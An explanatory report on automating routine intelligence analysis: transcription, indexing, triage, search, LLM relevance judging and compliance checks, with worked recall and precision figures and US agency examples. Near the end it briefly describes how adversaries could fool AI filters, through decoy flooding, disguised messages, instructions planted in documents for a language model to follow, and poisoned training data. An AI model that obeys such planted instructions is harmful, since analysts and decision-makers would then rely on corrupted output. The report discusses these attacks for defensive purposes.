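# Automating routine analytic work in intelligence agencies, and who answers for the results

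## What is the routine work of intelligence analysis, and how much of it do machines already do?

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into assessments for decision-makers such as ministers, military commanders and investigators. They draw on intercepted communications, reports from human sources, satellite images, diplomatic cables and published material, which are together called raw reporting. An assessment is called finished intelligence once colleagues have reviewed it and the agency has issued it.

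Much of the work behind an intelligence assessment is routine. People transcribe and translate recordings, label documents so that others can find them, decide what an analyst should read first, and mark each paragraph of the final text with the correct classification. These tasks require no reasoning about foreign governments. Agencies have used computers for parts of this work for decades, generally with a separate tool for each task. They can now attempt nearly all of it with one kind of system, the large language model, which learns from text and can translate, summarise, label, draft and answer questions. Agencies have also begun using these models for drafting, which few people would have called routine.

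### One report, from intercept to desk

Suppose, as a fictional example, that the American government wants to know whether a coastal state is buying anti-ship missiles. Collection officers add the telephone of the harbourmaster at the state's main naval port to a target list, and on Monday evening the collection system automatically records a nine-minute call between him and a freight agent. People decided which question to pursue and which telephone to target, subject to legal conditions.

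The next step is transcription, which turns the speech into text. The line is noisy, and the harbourmaster says either "pier four" or "pier fourteen". Translation follows, and the word he uses for what will arrive on Thursday can mean a consignment or a delegation. Both tasks are routine in the sense that a second linguist with the recording can check the answer, but they are hardly clerical. If the translator chooses "delegation", the call reads like arrangements for a ceremonial visit, and probably nobody writes a report about it.

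Indexing attaches labels to the text (the two speakers, the port, the date, the topic "arms transfers") so that later searches can find it. The harbourmaster's name is Yusuf, but older files spell it Yousef, Youssef and Jusuf, so a useful index has to link all four spellings to the same man. Triage ranks or filters the day's arrivals, which determines what the analyst reads first, or at all. Perhaps three thousand items reach her team that day and she can read sixty. Recall and precision measure how well a search or filter works. Recall is the share of the relevant items that it finds, and precision is the share of the items it returns that are relevant. The analyst notices low precision because it wastes her morning, but when recall is low she can miss the port call without knowing it. Agencies still treat indexing and triage as routine work because each decision is small.

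On Tuesday she reads the transcript of the call, and her work stops being routine. She knows that pier fourteen can bear a heavy crane and that pier four cannot. She finds a satellite image with new fencing around pier fourteen, and a two-year-old report from a human source about missile negotiations. She also considers that the cargo might be a coastal radar or a new harbour crane. The answer isn't in any recording, so she has to judge what the evidence amounts to, which is what her agency employs her to do.

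Drafting mixes routine work with judgement. The analyst writes a key judgement, which is a main conclusion with its likelihood and a level of confidence. She writes that the navy will probably take delivery of anti-ship missiles this week, and that the agency has low confidence in this assessment because it rests mostly on one ambiguous call. Choosing "probably" and "low" requires judgement, while building the endnotes, trimming the prose and drawing a map of the port are routine.

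A colleague, a manager and an editor then compare the draft with the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. Part of their review is a compliance check, which tests whether a text, query or record obeys the rules on law, classification, sourcing or tradecraft. For example, they check that every sourced statement has an endnote. Other parts require judgement, and reviewers can disagree sharply. In February, the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised for failing to meet the tradecraft standards and the requirement of political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of finished reports from the past decade. All 19 had presumably passed a review when the agency issued them, and it is not clear from the wording of the standards which reviewers applied them better.

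The last steps are marking and release. Officers classify each portion of the text separately, add metadata tags, and may write a "tearline", a version at a lower classification that more people can read. The US rules for this stage appear in *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's eighteen intelligence organisations. The freight agent in the call works for an American company, so the company's name counts as US person information. This is information about American citizens, residents or organisations, and US agencies may handle it only under special rules. The report therefore refers to "a US company". Marking and release are mostly routine, with some hard cases. A senior officer approves the report and remains accountable for it, whatever tools were used to produce it. On Wednesday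 afternoon a briefer hands it to a policymaker.

By then, the sentence about missiles is the product of a recording, a transcript, a translation, several index entries, a filter's score, an analyst's reading and three people's edits. A statement's provenance is the record of which sources, systems and people produced it. The policymaker sees a small part of that record in the endnotes.

### The standards a report has to meet

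Two ODNI directives set most of the rules for the port report's content. The Belfer Center (2024) traces them to a 2004 law that incorporated the findings of the commissions on the 11 September 2001 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. ODNI established its standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015 and June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. The fifth requirement is that it follow nine tradecraft standards:

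| Tradecraft standard | What it means for the port report |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | The harbourmaster has direct access to port plans, but his wording is ambiguous |
| Express and explain uncertainty | "Probably", with the reasons for doubt |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Keep "he mentioned an arrival on Thursday" apart from "the cargo is missiles" |
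| Analyse alternatives | Weigh the radar and the harbour crane |
| Show relevance to the reader and address implications | Explain what the missiles would mean for ships nearby |
| Argue clearly and logically | Put the main message first and acknowledge contrary evidence |
| Explain change or consistency | Tell the reader that last year's report judged a purchase unlikely |
| Make accurate judgements | Commit to a claim and a date that events can prove wrong |
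| Use visual information where it helps | Include the map of the pier |

Some of the rules on expressing uncertainty are quite mechanical. Analysts must choose their words for likelihood from a fixed scale of seven bands, running from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). "Probably" and "likely" both mean 55 to 80 per cent. Likelihood refers to the event, and confidence refers to the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. A report may not state both in the same sentence, which is why the key judgement above needed two. A simple program could catch many breaches of this rule. The directive leaves less mechanical questions, such as whether the radar explanation deserved a full paragraph, to analysts and their reviewers. Each agency must regularly evaluate its products against the standards and train its analysts in them every year.

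ODNI's directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the sourcing rules for the types of product that agencies designate. An analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, title and date, an identifier precise enough for a reader to retrieve it, the page where there is one, and separate classifications for the endnote, the extracted information and the whole document. A source descriptor, in the endnote or the main text, covers what affects the source's credibility, such as access, motive, age or possible deception. The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources taken together. In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing,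 but must reissue it with the sourcing complete within 30 days.

Two of the directive's provisions matter more now than when ODNI wrote them. Under the first, an endnote should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form, so an analyst who learned of the port call from a machine's summary would still have to cite the intercept itself. Under the second, the agency must keep a record, for at least a year, of sources that may vanish, such as the transcript of a chat session. ODNI had human conversations in mind, but the rule seems to fit a chatbot's answer equally well. ExecutiveGov reports that a newer standard sets out how agencies should cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

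### Volume against staff

Agencies justify automation mainly by saying that they collect more than their staff can examine. In *Small Satellites Big Data*, a 2017 speech, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the United States, estimated that analysing the next twenty years' imagery by hand would take eight million imagery analysts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public conversation from late 2024, a later director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, put the agency's entire staff at about 16,000, so the earlier estimate calls for 500 times as many analysts as the agency has employees of any kind.

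The figure of eight million is best taken as an illustration, because it was a forecast in a speech and rested on the assumption that people would otherwise examine everything, which no agency has ever done. But the amount of data is growing. In 2023 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, expected to quadruple its satellites within a decade and to deliver ten times as many signals and images. By March 2026 the NRO (2026) was describing its new constellation as collecting "a magnitude more data". NGA alone keeps more than 290 petabytes in a commercial cloud, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote*.

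Petabytes are a poor measure of the work involved in speech and text, and comparable public figures for these are hard to find. Images take up a lot of storage, whereas a transcript of the harbourmaster's call would take up a few kilobytes, and a linguist might still need an hour to produce it. Text is hard to keep up with because there are many items and few people who know the language.

How analysts spend their hours is a better guide to what automation might free. Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, reports an estimate that NGA's analysts may spend as much as half their time on imagery of familiar activity in places that everybody is already watching. Susan Kalweit, then the agency's director of analysis, wanted machines to take over that work so that people could study unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places. The estimate is tentative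 and comes from the agency itself, but it does describe analysts' time, which is in short supply.

### Why one kind of model can do so many of the tasks

Older AI tools each did one job. NGA, in a public explanation of generative AI, compares them to sophisticated calculators or pattern matchers. To handle the port call with such tools, an agency would need a speech recogniser for the language, a translation system for the language pair, a program to pick out names, a topic classifier and a rule-based checker for markings, each with its own training data and maintainers.

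By contrast, developers train a large language model on an enormous quantity of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment from the text so far. To predict well, the model needs grammar, a large stock of facts and a grasp of how languages correspond, all of which it acquires unevenly. Further training, on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, teaches it to follow instructions. In use, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user specifies the task in the request, so no one has to build a new tool for it. An analyst can give one model the port transcript and ask for an English version, then a list of the people in it with likely alternative spellings, then a two-sentence summary. She can also give it her draft and ask which sentences combine confidence with likelihood. Many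 current models also accept sound and images. An agent is a model that developers have connected to search engines and other software and allowed to carry out a series of steps by itself.

The same mechanism explains the model's characteristic weakness. The model produces likely text, and a sentence that names the wrong pier can be just as fluent as one that names the right pier. Using one model for many steps also removes a safeguard that the old patchwork provided by accident. If the model that translated "consignment" as "delegation" later checks the draft against its sources, it may well repeat the mistake and report no discrepancy.

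### Systems already in use

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate from 2019 to early 2024, gives one of the clearer accounts of what the agency was operating by then. She lists content triage, translation and transcription, which are three of the early steps in the port example. She also describes OSIRIS, which the CIA's open-source branch built and shared with other agencies. It uses a large language model to summarise published material and answer questions about it through a chatbot. Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS only helps specialists make sense of the material, and that the specialists write the analytic products themselves. In May 2024, an interviewer for Fortune (2024) knew of no other large language model in use across the CIA. A year later, at a talk reported by Vanderbilt University (2025),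 Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of artificial intelligence, described a central platform for deploying models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets, which suggests that the agency expects to run many models.

Automation is further along in imagery analysis. NGA runs Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply machine learning to surveillance footage and now has a regular budget line as a military programme. "This isn't an experiment," Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations audience. Experienced analysts label examples for Maven's models, which then find objects in satellite pictures.

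By June 2025 NGA had gone beyond using machines to assist analysts. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports Whitworth's account that some products reach commanders and senior officials labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), to warn readers that no person has touched them. The label, which is also generated by software, shows whether a machine interpreted the image or handled the distribution. NGA declined to publish the template. Whitworth said a human may need to double-check the machine in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. He had named the same three areas at the Council to sum up his agency's mission, so it is not obvious which products go out with no check.

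General-purpose chatbots have spread much more widely. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026. That count covers the whole department, most of which does no intelligence work, and doesn't show what people use the platform for. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), but the article names no task or system, so it is unclear which stages of the work between intercept and desk involved AI.

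### What the CIA announced in 2026

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public statement about AI in written analysis on 9 April 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington non-profit concerned with technology and national security. Most of what is known comes from two reporters' accounts. One appeared in the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW and was republished as Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The other appeared in Politico, was reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), and was summarised in The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The two accounts agree in outline but differ on some important points.

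Nextgov reports that the CIA "had" more than 300 AI projects the previous year, while Politico reports that it "tested" 300, for purposes such as processing large datasets and translating. A test may produce a tool that every analyst uses daily or only a slide deck, and neither account gives the proportion.

The report that Ellis described as a first is even harder to characterize. Nextgov wrote that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. Politico called it the agency's first "autonomous" intelligence report. Eight days after the speech, Semafor described it as written without human involvement. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or length, or explains who chose the topic, whether the report was sent out, or who read it beforehand. Directive 206 defines a disseminated analytic product as one that the agency has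 "reviewed or validated", so if the CIA's report was finished intelligence, some person or process reviewed it. If nobody did, it was an experiment, or perhaps a raw report, which people in the trade also call an intelligence report. It was also not clearly a first for American intelligence, because NGA was circulating labelled products ten months earlier, though finding objects in a picture is very different from writing an assessment.

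In the rest of the speech, Ellis said that within a couple of years the CIA will build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms, using a classified version of generative AI to help with "basic tasks". Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents, and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". He said humans will still make the key decisions.

Ellis's list of basic tasks included comparing drafts with tradecraft standards, editing for clarity and flagging trends for an analyst to examine, all of which would be routine work in the port example, or close to it. The list also included helping to draft key judgements. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts," but directive 203 defines judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions, so an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of a judgement is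 given a proposed conclusion as well as wording. She may reject it, but the machine would still have made the first choice between "probably" and "roughly even chance", which was the part of the port report that nobody could look up.

Ellis's superior, the CIA's director, told an industry audience on 30 June that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", according to the prepared text of Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. He argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk, a point that DiMolfetta (2026) also highlighted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Most of his specifics concerned purchasing. Buying a technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The goal is now six months for most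 purchases, and the agency had completed nearly 400 purchases in half a year. He also announced a drive to standardise the CIA's data and train officers in the new tools, and insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not say which risks count as smart, or what sort of error would lead the agency to correct its course.

Other plans are at an earlier stage. In September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, relays press reports, based on unnamed sources, that the agency is setting up a mission centre for AI and expects its new structure to be fully working in January 2027. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan,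 Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), by the CIA's former head of digital futures and two of its current strategists, acknowledges that its longer-term concepts depend on "substantial advances" in AI's ability to combine varied datasets. Models have improved a good deal since the paper was published in December 2025, so that caution may already be out of date. But turning a capable public model into a working system on a classified network, with access only to the right files, would still take work.

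### How little the public numbers measure

Officials have given figures for projects, users and purchases. These figures measure activity, and they could all rise sharply without an agency transcribing more calls correctly.

The closest thing to a performance figure comes from NGA. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that latency, the delay in running imagery through the agency's models to get detections, had improved by 80 per cent in a year, and he called this kind of speed the best measure of the agency's year. Speed clearly matters for warning of an attack, but in the same interview he also described the work as a mission in which "we have to be correct". The figure does not show how many of the detections were right or how many objects the models missed. It is also self-reported, covers only imagery and has no published baseline.

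None of these statements includes even that much about the text side of the work. To judge the automation of the port report, an outsider would need to know how often the transcription tool writes "four" when a speaker on a bad line says "fourteen", what share of relevant calls the triage filter drops, and how many of a machine's draft judgements analysts change before release. The CIA may well know some of this about its own systems. Inspectors have at least started to ask about imagery. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) announced a joint evaluation by the Pentagon's and NGA's inspectors general of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven.

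## How do machines index, search and sort intelligence, and what do they miss?

In the port example, the analyst read the harbourmaster's call because software had stored it under the right labels and a filter had picked it out of the day's three thousand arrivals. Either step could have lost the call without anyone noticing.

### From transcript to index entry

Indexing usually begins with extraction, in which a program marks the words in a text that name a person, place, organisation or date. Older programs relied on lists of names, or on patterns learned from texts that people had labelled by hand. A large language model can follow a written instruction instead, and can handle looser requests, such as listing everybody who promised to deliver something. Any of these tools can mistake a surname for a town, or miss a man the speakers call only "the uncle". They also work from the translator's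 text, so a translation error ends up in the index.

The system then has to decide whether two records concern the same person, a step that engineers call entity resolution. It compares the records field by field, and weighs each agreement by how much likelier it is between two records of one man than between records of two different men:

odds of a match = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Here m is the probability that a field agrees when both records belong to one person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one record in 100,000 belongs to Yusuf the harbourmaster, and that a new record agrees with his on name (allowing for spelling) and home town. If names agree in 95 per cent of true pairs (m) and 0.1 per cent of false ones (u), the match on name multiplies the odds that the record is his by 950. If towns agree in 90 per cent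 and 1 per cent, the match on town multiplies them by another 90. Together, the two matches raise the odds to 0.86 to 1, or a 46 per cent chance that the record is his.

A shared telephone number would probably settle whether the records match. The formula also treats the fields as independent, which they aren't if Yusuf is a common name in that town. A program that joins records too readily will put a stranger's calls in the harbourmaster's file, while a stricter one may leave half of his history unread under "Jusuf".

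One common way to sort documents by topic is to have people label a sample, train a classifier on it and run the classifier over the rest. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describes NSA researchers exploring this kind of sorting some years ago. An official in the same article warned that an algorithm behaves unpredictably on data unlike its training data, using face recognition as the example.

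Labels also depend on local habits. *The Intelligence Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported before today's models existed that labelling standards differed between agencies and even within them, so analysts had to do much of the collating themselves. If one office files the port call under "port administration", a colleague elsewhere who searches "arms transfers" won't see it. Public error rates for agencies' own extraction, matching and labelling are hard to find.

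### Searching by word and by meaning

The oldest kind of computer search works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, the system stores a list of the documents that contain it. It ranks results by a formula that gives more weight to rare words and to words that a document repeats. This works well for a ship's name or a telephone number, but an analyst who searches for "missile" won't find the port call, because neither man used the word.

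A skilled searcher gets around this by listing the synonyms and euphemisms that people might use. Language models can write such queries too, though less reliably on the published evidence. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compared their queries with human ones for systematic reviews, which are surveys that try to find every study on a question. Average recall was about 15 per cent lower than with the human queries, compared with gaps of 35 and 60 per cent in an earlier study. But with one prompt, recall ranged from 3 to 58 per cent depending on the model, against 72 per cent for the human queries. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

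Search by meaning uses embeddings. A model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training pushes the arrows of passages with similar meanings towards the same direction. The system converts the query q in the same way and returns the documents d whose arrows lie closest to it, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

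similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The value is 1 when the arrows for two passages point the same way and close to 0 when the passages have little in common. A query about missile deliveries can now bring up a call about a consignment that needs a heavy crane. But this method is less exact, and puts "pier four" and "pier fourteen" in almost the same place. According to a 2026 article in Just Security, language models can also interpret allusive language and draw together thousands of intercepted documents that earlier tools could handle only one at a time.

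Many systems now run both kinds of search, merge the two ranked lists, and have a language model reorder the result. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides a good comparison of the methods. TREC is a long-running evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which research teams run their systems on the same collection. In this track, the collection was a large set of web pages cut into passages. The queries were two or three sentences long, and the institute's assessors judged the results for 22 of them.

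| Search method | Ranking quality, top 30 (1 is perfect) | Share of known relevant passages in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.35 | 11% |
| Embeddings alone | 0.50 | 16% |
| Keywords with weights and related terms added by a model | 0.60 | 21% |
| Weighted keywords merged with embeddings | 0.60 | 23% |
| The same, reordered by a language model | 0.65 | 23% |
| Best-ranked submission | 0.69 | 23% |

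Reordering by a language model improved the first results a reader sees, but did not bring a larger share of the relevant passages into the top hundred. The figures in the last column are low partly because of broad queries. If 400 passages are relevant, a list of 100 can contain at most a quarter of them. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) explains that researchers therefore measure recall against a judging budget, the number of documents someone can assess, and often let the budget grow with the number of relevant documents known to exist. An analyst's budget doesn't grow that way. If she has time to read sixty items, she can read only sixty whether ten or a thousand are relevant. TREC's assessors also judged only passages that some team's system had returned, so a relevant passage that every system missed does not count against any of them.

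### Answers in place of documents

In the newest systems, the analyst types a question, the system retrieves passages and passes them to a language model, and the model writes an answer with citations. The analyst never sees the ranked list. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the CIA's OSIRIS chatbot is a tool of this general type.

It creates new ways to lose or distort information. The search may not retrieve the port call, or the model may leave it out of the answer or cite it for something that neither speaker said. The TREC teams were limited to 400 words per answer. Upadhyay and colleagues used software to list the essential facts for each query and check the answers against the list. The best systems included 43 per cent of those facts. Human assessors then checked whether the first source cited for each sentence supported it, giving half marks for partial support.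 Only 15 of 55 submissions scored above one half. The test was strict, because a second citation might have supported the sentence, but an analyst who follows only one link per sentence is making the same check.

Fuller answers also tended to have weaker support. The submission with the best-supported sentences scored 84 per cent for support, but its answers contained only 14 per cent of the essential facts. It was labelled as using no language model. A language model grading the citations in place of the human assessors gave nearly every submission a higher score.

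### A million items, two hundred of which matter

Recall and precision have simple formulas. Let TP (true positives) be the relevant items that a filter flags, FN (false negatives) the relevant items that it discards, and FP (false positives) the irrelevant items that it flags. Then:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose an agency takes in 1,000,000 items, of which 200 matter. Its filter flags 95 per cent of the items that matter (its recall) and 1 per cent of those that don't (its false-alarm rate).

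| | Flagged | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that matter | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Items that don't | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| Total | 10,188 | 989,812 | 1,000,000 |

The filter removes 99 per cent of the pile, but only 190 of the 10,188 items it flags are useful, a precision of 1.9 per cent. One analyst reading sixty items a day would need 170 days to get through them, so the agency would also have to rank the flagged items, and those near the bottom would in effect be discarded.

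She will discover the false alarms on the first morning and complain about them. The ten discarded items produce no complaint. A conscientious manager might draw a random sample of 3,000 discarded items and have people read every one, which is weeks of work. The chance that the sample contains even one of the ten is about 3 per cent:

1 − (1 − 3,000/989,812)¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The reviewers would have to read about 256,000 discarded items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one relevant item. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 is statistically compatible with as many as 990 relevant items in the discard pile, which would make the filter's recall 16 per cent rather than 95.

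Analysts see a filter's false alarms but not its omissions, which probably skews how people adjust these systems. Most filters score each item and flag everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms that analysts complain about but increases omissions. To check for omissions, an agency can do better than a plain random sample. It can concentrate its sampling just below the threshold, or add items it knows to be relevant to the intake and count how many the filter flags. It can also run a second filter of a different design. If the first filter has caught 90 per cent of the relevant items that the second one finds, it may be catching around 90 per cent of all relevant items. That estimate is too high when both filters miss the same items, as they tend to do with unusual ones.

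American agencies intend to filter much more of what they collect. On 8 September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, said that "volume has always been a problem" and that with AI "we could triage so much more", as DiMolfetta reported. He expected tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster". Neither remark addresses how much relevant material the systems would miss. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief in 2026 describes an NSA language programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can focus on a small fraction of millions of intercepts. In August an NSA official said in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that people give final approval to ensure that AI systems comply with the law. This safeguard limits what the systems may do, but it won't recover a call that one of them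 has ranked too low.

In 2021, NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of a federal AI commission's final report, urged agencies to put all available data through AI systems before any human review. Analysts would then see an item the AI had discarded only if someone went looking for it.

### Language models as judges of relevance

Triage by language model means giving the model a question and a document and asking whether the document is relevant. Researchers have tested this extensively because they want to replace the human assessors who grade search engines.

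*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on queries and passages that TREC assessors had already graded. On a yes-or-no judgement, the models rated 19 to 45 per cent of the passages higher than the human assessors had, and 2 to 11 per cent lower. For triage, over-rating is less dangerous than under-rating, because it adds reading time rather than losing relevant passages. But the 2 to 11 per cent is a share of all passages, and only relevant ones can be under-rated, so the share of relevant passages lost must be higher.

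The models' confidence did not help to identify mistakes, because the average probability they gave their answers was nearly the same for wrong answers as for right ones, at 87 per cent or more. In a second test the models had to choose the better of two passages, and in 24 to 45 per cent of cases they changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right at least 85 per cent of the time, so asking twice with the order reversed is an easy and useful check. These models had between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, but an agency with millions of items to sort has a reason to prefer small models because they are cheap to run.

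Larger models also had trouble with fine distinctions. In the TREC evaluation, models graded passages from 0 to 4, and the best model matched the human assessor's grade 34 per cent of the time. Its kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Exact matches are hard to achieve on a five-point scale, and some of the disagreements were presumably between neighbouring grades.

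The same research contains a much more favourable result, that machine judges are fairly good at ranking whole search systems. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), a machine judge and human assessors each ranked 33 submissions, and roughly 84 per cent of pairs came out in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.678). This result is easy to misapply to decisions about single items. A ranking of systems averages over many judgements, so individual errors partly cancel, but no averaging corrects the error when a filter drops the harbourmaster's call.

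Bigger models may not solve the problem by themselves. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found no clear advantage for large or reasoning models, and suggested that the difficulty is calibration, since the models disagree about how relevant a document must be to count. Small classifiers trained on human judgements for each topic did better. If that holds for intelligence, someone who understands the question still has to label examples for each new topic.

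### Evidence from legal review

The closest well-studied version of this task is document review in American litigation. Each side must search its own files and hand over every document "responsive" to the other's request, and a judge may ask how it knows that it has found them. Software was already effective at this work long before language models. In a 2009 TREC exercise, people working with software searched 569,034 emails for topics to which 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of the messages were relevant. Their results ranged from 67 per cent precision with 87 per cent recall to 88 per cent precision with 69 per cent recall. These figures imply false-alarm rates below 1 per cent, so the filter in the million-item example is realistic.

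In the most discussed recent test, the law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR, with a conventional review of 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry in June 2026. In the conventional review, software learned from the reviewers' decisions and showed them the documents most likely to be responsive first. To score both, a legal expert independently read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The AI tool had flagged 64 of the 73 (88 per cent recall), and the conventional review had found 47 (64 per cent). Precision, the share of flagged documents that were responsive, was 29 per cent for the AI tool and 39 per cent for the reviewers. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary in the legal technology press, that the AI review took one lawyer 18 hours, while the conventional review took 24 people 1,123 hours.

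Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the comparison was uneven. Redgrave had counted everything the AI tool flagged, but in the conventional review it had counted only documents that junior lawyers also approved. If junior lawyers make the final decision in both reviews, recall is 64 per cent for the conventional review and 59.5 per cent for the AI tool. If the software alone decides, recall is 97 per cent for the older software and 88 per cent for the AI tool. This last comparison makes the older software look better than it is, because it had sent 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three quarters, to the reviewers. Cormack and Grossman accept that a review on those terms would cost too much.

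Their stronger evidence concerns a more economical method, in which they have some stake because they devised it. It learned from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, roughly matched the AI tool, and took eight seconds to run after less than an hour of preparing the documents. It agreed with the expert slightly more often than the lawyers who had trained it did. After this reanalysis, the claim that generative AI finds more than older methods looks weak, but the claim that it can match a large human team at a hard yes-or-no question with far less labour still looks fairly sound.

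The human team's results may matter more for intelligence agencies. The software had shown the junior lawyers nearly all of the expert's 73 documents, and they marked about a third of those as not responsive. The team then ran the standard quality check, sampling the documents it had set aside, and this check indicated that the team had caught 100 per cent of the responsive material. Cameron explains that the check failed because a document that a reviewer wrongly rejected left the pile and became a training example for the software. The error therefore trained the software to reject similar documents, and the check could not detect it. Only the independent sample from the whole collection showed that the true figure was 64 per cent.

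The expert was also an imperfect standard. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed his mind on ten. Either he had missed at least 12 per cent of the responsive documents, or the AI's fluent reasoning had led him to accept some wrongly, and the study had no second expert to settle which. Disagreement on this scale is normal. In older comparisons collected by Cormack and Grossman, two professional reviewers judged the same documents and agreed on only 16 to 35 per cent of those that at least one of them called relevant.

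Precision measured on a collection with many relevant documents is a poor guide to precision on one with few, so results from legal review need adjusting before anyone applies them to intercepts. Relevant documents made up about 7 per cent of the Redgrave collection, but they make up only 0.02 per cent of the million-item example. The AI tool's figures imply that it flagged about 17 per cent of the irrelevant documents. At that rate, the 175 relevant items it found among a million would come with some 173,000 false alarms. It would probably do better in practice, because most of what an agency collects is more obviously irrelevant than one drug company's files.

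### When the question changes, and when somebody is trying to fool the filter

Intelligence questions change more than document requests in a lawsuit, which are written down and mostly stay fixed. Suppose that until last week the government cared about the coastal state's fishing fleet, and the agency had tuned its filter accordingly. A call in March about strengthening pier fourteen was irrelevant, and the filter correctly discarded it. When the question changes to missiles, that call becomes some of the best evidence available. The filter did not malfunction, and it would have scored perfectly on a test in March.

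An agency can limit the damage by keeping the material its filters reject, where the law and its storage budget allow, and running the new question over it. Language models make this easier, since an instruction can be rewritten in a minute, whereas a classifier needs freshly labelled examples. But the recall measured for the fishing question doesn't apply to the missile question, so the agency has to measure it again. Rewriting instructions doesn't help with a question that nobody has thought to ask, which is one reason for analysts to spend some time browsing unfiltered material.

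The other difference from legal work is that some of the people who produce the material know a machine will read it. Unlike the opioid companies' employees, a foreign intelligence service may well be writing to mislead a classifier. It could flood a channel with decoys to lower the filter's precision until analysts stop trusting it, or disguise an important message as routine business to lower the filter's recall. It could also plant instructions in a document, because a language model receives its own instructions and the documents as one stream of text and may follow the planted ones. CSIS also raised the possibility of an intruder inserting false examples into the training data.

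This risk is worth taking seriously even without a public case from an intelligence agency. Yu and colleagues found that a model's judgment can change with surface features such as a passage's length and the words it shares with the query, and they cite earlier work in which irrelevant passages stuffed with query terms fooled the models. The 2021 commission warned that the spread of AI could leave American agencies more exposed to deception. Detection tools exist, but DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts* reports that experts see a constant arms race between people who fabricate material and people who build detectors.

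The partial defences are mostly the same measures that catch honest errors. An agency can run filters of different designs, so that one trick is less likely to defeat them all. It can also keep the original item behind every summary and have people read a sample of what the machines discard. Sampling works poorly against deception, however, for the same reason as in the million-item example. An adversary hiding one message needs the filter to fail only once, and when it does, the agency sees the same thing it would see on a day when nothing important arrived.

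## Can machine translation and transcription be relied on?

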